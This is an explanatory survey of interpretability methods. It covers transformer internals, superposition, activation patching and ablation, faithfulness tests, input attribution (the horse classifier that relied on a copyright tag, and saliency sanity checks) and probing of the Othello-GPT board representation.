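# How different interpretability methods reveal different aspects of model computation

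## What there is to explain inside a model

Interpretability is the study of how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. The field exists because engineers choose a neural network's architecture and training procedure but do not write the computation that training produces. Training produces a very large set of numbers without labels. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computation itself, as opposed to comparing inputs with outputs.

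*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces efforts to explain what happens inside neural networks to work in the 1980s on how networks spread a concept over many units. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised the filters of an image network and found edge detectors in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. Other researchers soon found single units in text models that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line. Most current work studies the transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude.

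### One token through a transformer

A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "A report about the Impressionists". The next word should be "has" rather than "have", because the verb agrees with "report", not with the plural noun "Impressionists". The model computes its prediction at the last token, so information about "report" has to reach that position.

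The first step is a lookup. An embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the row for "Impressionists" becomes the starting vector at that position. From there on the vector is called the residual stream: every layer reads from it and adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced this way of describing transformers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer makes two additions, one from its attention heads and one from its MLP:

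$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention adds its output. Since layers only add to the stream, a later layer can remove something only by adding its negative.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at that position and every earlier one. It compares the query with each key to give each position a weight, and the weights sum to one. The head takes a transformed copy of the stream at each of those positions, averages the copies using these weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. One pair of matrices determines where the information comes from, and another pair determines what gets copied. In the example, a head that puts most of its weight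 on "report" could copy the information that the subject is singular to the current position.

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, and passes each number through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Each resulting number is one neuron's activation. A second matrix converts the list back into a vector to add to the stream.

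After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so the logit for "has" is also a sum, with one term for the embedding, one for each head and one for each MLP. This decomposition treats layer normalisation as fixed, although it is a rescaling step that varies with the input. Each term covers only a component's direct contribution, so a head that supplied "singular" to a later MLP may have a direct term near zero and still be indispensable.

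All the matrices in this account are weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every prompt. They produce activations, such as the stream vectors and neuron values. The attention proportions are also activations, because they change with the prompt even though the query and key matrices are fixed. Someone who studies activations learns about the inputs they ran, while an argument from the weights can cover every input. But weights are hard to interpret without knowing what the numbers they multiply represent.

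### Features as directions

Interpretability researchers look for features, which are properties of the input or of the model's own state that the activations represent. They usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes an activation vector as a sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". A later layer can pick out such a feature with a single multiplication, which is one reason to expect networks to store features this way. Barez and colleagues treat the assumption that features are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

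There is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered "any function of the input", which is too broad, and "any property people understand", which would exclude properties that a protein-folding model represents but chemists have not discovered. They leaned towards a third definition, a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, but conceded that it is slightly circular.

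Feature directions need not line up with neurons. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect them to, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would leave every output unchanged. Alignment is more likely in an MLP, where the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, but many MLP neurons still respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

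*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, are stored in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means the first feature is on, and a negative $h$ means the second is. A decoder that treats the two signs separately is wrong only when both features are on and cancel, which happens with probability $p^2$. If each feature appears once in a hundred inputs, that is one input in ten thousand, and the decoder accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder accounts for 50%, however rare the features are. A linear decoder can therefore do badly on information that a nonlinear one recovers almost perfectly. That large language models store features this way is still a hypothesis, and neurons with several meanings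 do not prove it, since rotating a set of non-overlapping directions also produces them.

### Six questions about one small network

Suppose now that someone knows every weight in a network. There are still several different things to ask about what it does. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a network that makes the differences easy to see. It takes three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and outputs their sum. It has three hidden units:

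$$A = x + y \qquad B = x + y + z \qquad C = z$$

The output weights are 0 for $A$, 1 for $B$ and 0 for $C$. On the input 1, 2, 3 the units take the values 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6.

| Question | Answer for the input 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered? | All three: raising any digit by one raises the output by one |
| What information is present? | $x+y$ in $A$, the total in $B$, $z$ in $C$ |
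| What information is used? | The total in $B$ |
| Which parts use it? | The weight from $B$ to the output |
| What algorithm do the weights carry out? | One three-way addition, with no intermediate sum |
| What is a state about? | $A$ and $C$ both hold 3, which stands for $x+y$ in one and for $z$ in the other |

Neither $A$ nor $C$ affects the output, so the network does not add the first two digits and then add the third. An analyst who checked only what is present would naturally conclude that it does, because they would find $x+y$ in one unit and $z$ in another, without error, on every input.

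Trained networks can mislead in the same way. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. In controlled tests, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that probes can predict a property with high accuracy even when the network's task does not require it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about what a network uses.

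Measuring a part's influence on the output can also miss what the part represents. Geiger and colleagues built a second network that adds four digits, with one hidden unit for the first pair and another for the second. Given 3, 4, 5, 2, both units hold 7 and the output is 14. Integrated gradients, which scores each part's contribution to the output, assigns 7 to each unit. These scores are correct, but they don't show that the two units summarise different inputs.

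The question of what a state is about is the hardest of the six to settle. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. The cell's activity correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects and with a bit of texture, and correlation alone does not determine which of these it represents. The paper also distinguishes information that a state carries from information in a usable format. Signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but a linear decoder can extract it only after further processing. The first problem would arise in the three-digit network if every input happened to satisfy $z = x + y$. $A$ and $C$ would then always be equal, and nobody could tell which was which by watching them.

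### Observing and intervening

Neural networks are unusually easy to experiment on because a researcher can record or change any internal value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses terms from causal inference to distinguish the observational data produced by running inputs through the network and recording activations from the interventional data produced by altering the computation from outside.

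Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a chatbot's refusals to show what each kind of evidence supports. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer. But the layer may not produce refusals, since some other concept in an earlier layer might influence both its activations and the refusals. If overwriting those activations changes the refusal rate, that is evidence that they affect refusal on the prompts tested. It doesn't show whether this is the only mechanism of refusal, or whether the effect would hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

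A single intervention refutes the two-step story in the three-digit network. When the network runs on 4, 5, 6, $A$ is 9. We then run it on 1, 2, 3 with $A$ overwritten to 9. If the network added $z$ to the value in $A$, the output would be 12, but it stays at 6. Copying $B$ from the first run in the same way changes the output to 15. Copying an activation from one run into another is called activation patching.

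Ablation removes a component's contribution to see how much worse the model does. A network cannot run with a blank in it, so the experimenter has to replace the component's value with another, commonly zero, the component's average, or its value on some other randomly chosen input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, even though it looks neutral. In the small network, setting $B$ to zero replaces the true total with a false one, so the network outputs 0, which is the correct answer for the input 0, 0, 0.

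Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they find the constant that harms the model least and use it as the replacement. They compared methods on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, using a task where it must complete a sentence with the right name. For the median component, their method caused 11% of the damage caused by zeroing and 33% of the damage caused by inserting the average. Most of the damage from zeroing that component therefore came from the inserted value rather than the loss of information. This makes a component's measured importance hard to interpret without knowing which replacement value was used.

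### Faithfulness and plausibility

The two-step story about the small network is easy to believe but wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for separating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model does. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that situation.

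Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinions cannot be the test of whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They argue that users' success with the explanation cannot be the test either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they would trust the model at the right moments and make better decisions, even though the highlights misdescribe the model every time.

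The test has to compare the explanation with the model, but "accurately reflects" does not specify how. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that the general requirement leaves open what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results into a score. These choices can determine whether an explanation passes. The two-step story gets a perfect score if it is judged by how well $x+y$ can be decoded from $A$, but it fails if it is judged by what happens when someone overwrites $A$. For this reason, Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from a feature that is statistically detectable to an account that correctly predicts the results of new interventions.

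Jacovi and Goldberg also propose abandoning the idea that an explanation is either faithful or not. Any explanation simplifies, so it will fail to match the model on some inputs, and it is useful to know how often this happens and on which inputs. Even a graded score depends on the test used to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues examined three established tests for explanations that mark parts of an input as important, and showed that any two of the tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

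## Input attribution and an image classifier that relied on a copyright tag

Input attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it mattered to a model's output. In an image, the parts are usually pixels, and researchers display the scores as a heatmap, also called a saliency map. In one well-known case, heatmaps showed that a classifier recognised horses partly by the photographer's copyright tag.

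### The horse classifier

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a set of 9,963 photographs for testing whether a program can recognise 20 kinds of object, including horses. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two programs on it. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics over many small patches of the image and feeds them to a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The network was better overall, with a mean average precision of 72% against 60%, but only slightly better on horses, at 81.6% against 80.5%.

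To find out what each program's decisions depended on, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts from the model's output score and works backwards. At each step it divides the score $R_j$ of a unit $j$ among that unit's inputs, in proportion to what each one contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}} R_j$$

The process gives every pixel a share of the original output, and the shares add up to approximately that output. For one horse photograph, the network's heatmap covered the horse, while almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap lay over a copyright tag in the bottom-left corner.

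Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found similar tags in about a fifth of the horse images, where they had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. When they erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's output stayed virtually the same. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier detected a horse. The heatmap had drawn attention to the tag, and these edits confirmed that the tag could change the classifier's decision.

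Researchers call this a Clever Hans strategy. Hans was a horse that seemed to understand language but was responding to his questioners' facial expressions, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024).

Four in five horse images had no tag, so the classifier must also have used other cues. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps for horse images by similarity and found four clusters. The relevant area was the horse and rider in one cluster, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and the tag in the remaining two, one for portrait images and one for landscape images. The same analysis showed that the neural network partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding that made the photographs square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. People had already inspected the network's heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this flaw.

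### Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values

There are several other ways to compute the scores, and they measure different things. The simplest is the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output $f$ changes with input $i$. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared gradients with LRP on a network that played the video game Breakout. LRP gave high scores to the ball, while the gradient was largest in the area around the ball, because moving the ball there would have changed the network's prediction most.

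Gradients miss an input's influence once the output has levelled off. For example, the function $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ rises with $x$ until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though changing $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients address this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $b$, such as an all-black image, to the actual input:

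$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

For $\min(x,1)$ with $x = 2$ and $b = 0$, the line passes through the points $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so the integral is ½, and multiplying by $x - b = 2$ gives a score of 1. That is exactly the difference between $f(2)$ and $f(0)$. This match is an instance of the completeness axiom, which integrated gradients always satisfy:

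$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(b)$$

The scores depend on the baseline. With $b = 1.5$, the whole line lies on the flat part of the function, and the score is 0. The formula also gives a score of 0 to any input that equals its baseline value, so with an all-black baseline, black pixels score 0 however much the model depends on them.

Shapley values divide the same difference in another way. Start with every input at its baseline value, switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and record how much the output changes at each switch. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. In a formula, where $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in the set $S$ have their actual values and $n$ is the number of inputs:

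$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Suppose a model outputs 1 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is 1, and both inputs are 1. If we start with both at 0 and switch them to 1 one at a time, the first switch raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each input comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is ½. The number of sets of inputs doubles with each additional input, so for images SHAP, the standard software for Shapley attribution, approximates the values by hiding blocks of pixels together.

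### Heatmaps from random weights

Researchers often judged attribution methods by how sensible the heatmaps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether a heatmap depends on what the model has learned. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output down, and recomputed the heatmap at each stage. A heatmap that reflects the learned weights should change. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network.

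Gradients and Grad-CAM, which scores image regions using the last convolutional layer, passed the weight test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps did not change however many layers had random weights. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed. Maps from both failed methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

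Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the sizes of the scores stayed correlated with the originals. But the correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline survived because the method multiplies an averaged gradient by the input, so the shape of the image remains visible even when the gradient is noise.

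Later work disputed what failing the test means. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. Trained and untrained networks may both produce heatmaps that highlight the digit, so the maps could be similar because of the task. They built tasks in which only part of the image determines the answer. In one, a network was given two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and had to label only the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso in the trained network and both photographs in an untrained one, so it passed.

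Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) questioned what passing the randomisation test shows in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A heatmap of pure noise does very well on the test because it does not correlate with any other map. They also argued that a faithful heatmap should partly survive when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, so the lake should score low both before and after randomisation. In a different test, which blurs image regions in order of their scores and records how the prediction falls, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients. Several of these researchers developed LRP, which does poorly on the randomisation test, but the argument about noise does not depend on LRP.

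The original finding has partly held up. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), all the methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomized weights. Binder and colleagues also cite a reanalysis in which integrated gradients passes the test when the signs of the scores are considered. Researchers still use the test on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Although the test cannot show that a particular heatmap is right, it is a reasonable way to catch a method that ignores the weights, provided the task gives trained and untrained networks something different to respond to.

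### Three tests that disagree

Researchers judge an explanation of a single output by changing the input and checking whether the output responds as the explanation implies. The three conflicting tests that Shanklin and colleagues examined all work this way. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for its answer, $\phi$ the list of attribution scores, and $R$ the set of inputs that the explanation marks as important.

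$$\mathrm{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

$$\mathrm{Sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}) \qquad \mathrm{Comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Infidelity is the average squared error when the attribution scores are used to predict how a random perturbation $I$ changes the model's output. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only the inputs in $R$ are kept, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those inputs are removed, so higher is better.

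A model that computes "$x_1$ or $x_2$" is enough to make them disagree. Both inputs are 1, and deleting an input sets it to 0. Each perturbation for infidelity deletes one input at random. $R$ contains every input with a score above zero.

| Explanation | Attribution scores | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
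| Only $x_1$ matters | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both matter equally | ½, ½ | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither matters | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Infidelity depends on the choice of perturbations. If they switch off one input at a time, "neither matters" scores best, because the output never changes. If they switch off both inputs together, "both matter equally" has an infidelity of 0 and "neither matters" has an infidelity of 1. The explanation "only $x_1$ matters" has perfect sufficiency, because $x_1$ alone keeps the output at 1, but it has the worst possible comprehensiveness, because $x_2$ keeps the output at 1 when $x_1$ is removed.

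Sufficiency and comprehensiveness do not rank any two of these explanations in opposite orders, but Shanklin and colleagues constructed an example where the two measures disagree. Their model has four inputs and a score of 20 when all are on. Keeping only inputs 2 and 3 leaves a score of 7, and keeping only 3 and 4 leaves 6, so the explanation that highlights 2 and 3 does better on sufficiency. Deleting 2 and 3 leaves a score of 5, while deleting 3 and 4 leaves 1, so the explanation that highlights 3 and 4 does better on comprehensiveness. A third explanation does best on infidelity when the perturbations remove one input at a time, because the scores it assigns to inputs 1 to 4 are exactly the amounts by which removing each one lowers the model's score, which are 12, 3, 2 and 1. Its top two inputs, 1 and 2, do worst of the three pairs on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

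The tests conflict because each is based on a different interpretation of the explanation. A set of highlighted words could mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words are enough to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test therefore has to depend on how people will use the explanation.

They try this out on credit denials. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant the "principal reasons". Wells Fargo researchers proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley value, with an approved applicant as the baseline. In their example, the baseline was well within the approved range. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline close to the approval threshold. The notice is supposed to tell applicants where they fell short, and an example in the official guidance compares them with people who scored at or slightly above the passing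 mark.

The setting gives less guidance when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, even though correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Scoring each factor by the effect of changing it alone would fix this case, but it would fail when an applicant has two factors and either is enough to cause the same increase in the score. Changing only one would have no effect, so the notice would mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the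 notice supports a particular kind of baseline but does not determine how to treat interactions.

### What complete methods cannot tell a user

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) showed that, for some common questions, completeness guarantees very little about accuracy. The paper's theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

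The theorem concerns what happens when one input changes near its current value, for example whether a higher income would raise or lower someone's chance of a loan. It has two main conditions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes in question, as an all-black image normally does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include functions that have any given shape near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere, which is true of moderately sized ReLU networks. Then any rule for answering the question from the attribution scores satisfies

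$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If the question is whether the output falls as income rises, sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when it does, and specificity is the probability of answering no when it doesn't, both for the worst-case model. Flipping a coin without looking at the model gives ½ for each, which already reaches the limit.

Two models with a single input show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. The first model is $f(x) = x$. The second rises twice as steeply to 1.5 at $x = 0.75$, then falls at the same rate to 1 at $x = 1$. Both models go from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, so any complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in $x$ raises the output of the first model and lowers the output of the second. The general proof similarly adjusts the model far from the input to produce any desired score,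 while leaving it unchanged near the input.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the scores to predict whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients were sometimes much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that they are right. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied several attribution methods to features inside GPT-2 small. The methods agreed with one another far better than with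 the measured effects of interventions.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then running the model on many altered inputs. For a test of whether a model is sensitive to any of ten pixels in a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change faster than the input. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this on a small scale when they erased the copyright tag and reran the classifier.

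*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the inputs are collinear (some largely duplicate the information in others). Equally good models can then rely on different inputs, so a ranking that is correct for one is wrong for another. Similarly, the tag and the horse often appeared together in the horse photographs, and two classifiers had nearly the same accuracy although one relied on the tag and the other on the horse.

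### Between input and output

Even a perfect set of input scores would not explain how a network computes its output. The network in the previous section adds three digits in one step. Another network could add the first two digits and then add the third to the result. For the input 1, 2, 3 and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients and Shapley values give 1, 2 and 3 in both networks, and the gradients are all 1. These methods depend only on how the output varies with the input, which is the same in both networks.

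LRP passes through a model's internal units, but it still returns a score for each pixel. The horse heatmaps showed where the tag was but not how the classifier detected it. The classifier might have responded to the shapes of particular letters or to a patch of fine, high-contrast detail. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote that an ideal explanation would extract "the whole causal chain from input to output", and that no such explanation was available. Telling the two adding networks apart requires examining the values inside them.

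## Probes and the board state in a model that predicts Othello moves

Researchers often study a network with probes, which predict a property from its activations. One of the best-studied cases is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. It is a convenient test because a short program can compute what is on every square from the moves, so researchers can check a probe's predictions.

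### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours on the board, which keep changing.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of Othello moves such as "F4" and "D6". The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move (the four central squares start filled). The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, and nothing in the input indicated that B4 is next to C4. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 championship games. On new games, the random-game model's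 top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5% for the championship model and 93% for an untrained network.

Memorisation does not explain this. Li and colleagues also trained a version without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. The two main remaining explanations were that the model had learned a long list of correlations between moves, or that it computed the state of the board and used it to find legal moves.

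### Training a probe

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. They ran the model on many games, recorded the residual stream $x$ at a given layer after each move, and paired it with the true state of the square. A linear probe turns $x$ into three probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row of 512 numbers for each possible answer, so each answer has its own direction in activation space. Training adjusts $W$ to make the correct answer more probable but does not change the model's weights. The researchers kept a fifth of the data for testing.

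The linear probes' error rate never fell below 20%, which was only slightly better than the 27% or so for the same probes on a network with random weights. A nonlinear probe, which has its own hidden layer, was wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the seventh layer, compared with about 26% on the random network.

These results show that a small network can compute the board from Othello-GPT's activations. But the moves determine the board, and *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a model's activations cannot contain information that was not in its input. A sufficiently powerful probe could extract the moves from the activations and compute the board from them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to the nonlinear probes. The result from the random network partly answers it, because that network also preserves some information about the moves, yet the same kind of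 probe did much worse on it.

Random networks are a useful comparison because probes can do surprisingly well on them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a simple probe trained on activations from a language model with random weights predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45. A word kept its tag wherever it appeared, so a probe could learn the task only by memorising the tag for each word. Selectivity is the difference between the two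 accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was slightly more accurate than the linear one, but it learned meaningless tags almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would make their tags easier to memorise.

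If so, success on a control task depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem when its new probing method scored lowest on selectivity, while other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone.

A control is most useful when it targets a specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether activation patching with a state from a model's chain of thought will succeed. Patching with earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls.

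### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes on Othello-GPT failed because of how the researchers had labelled the discs. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same model with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, while their linear probes with the labels "black", "white" and "empty" never got above 75%.

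A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let $t$ be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

$$c = m \times t$$

If the activations represent $m$ and $t$ as two directions, a linear probe can add a multiple of one to a multiple of the other, but no such sum gives their product. The linear probe can still recognise empty squares, which make up about 53% of the total. Guessing the colours of the rest would give an overall accuracy of about 76%, close to the observed 75%. A nonlinear probe succeeds because it can learn to multiply $m$ and $t$.

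A probe can score low because the information is missing or because it is present in a form that the labels don't match. Li and colleagues had concluded from low linear-probe scores that the board representation was "nonlinear in an essential way". Their labels, black and white, are natural categories to someone looking at a board, but the rules treat both players alike, so "mine" and "yours" let the model use the same computation on every turn. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They imagine a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects. It represents distance nonlinearly, but it is linear in squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity.

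*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the "mine" and "yours" probes with a demanding baseline, which was how much of the board someone could predict by assuming that discs never change colour. The linear probe closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score, so most of its success on the hard part of the problem cannot come from tracking where players have moved.

Separate probes for each square can also hide structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats a disc's square and its owner as separate concepts and finds structure common to the directions the individual probes learned.

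### Changing the board inside the model

As the three-digit network showed, a network can hold information that it does not use. To test whether Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the residual stream until their nonlinear probe gave a different answer for it. They used gradient descent, the same procedure that trains a network, but applied it to the activations:

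$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $B'$ is the edited board, $L$ measures how far the probe's prediction is from it, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The researchers repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards, because if they edited only one layer, the next could restore the original disc from earlier information.

The researchers then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 cases, the model averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. On boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. A merely correlated signal would be unlikely to produce these results, because the new predictions matched a specific board that could not have appeared in training.

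With the right labels, Nanda and colleagues could change a disc from "yours" to "mine" just by adding a multiple of the "mine" direction to the residual stream at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the more complicated method. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc from the model's representation, with 0.02 errors. These experiments are much stronger evidence that the model uses its representation of the board than the probe's accuracy is.

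### Many local rules

The probes and edits don't show how the model works out the board. People usually update the board after each move, but Othello-GPT, which has eight layers, cannot do that for a whole game. Each update needs the result of the previous one, so a 60-move game would require 60 layers, as Nanda and colleagues note.

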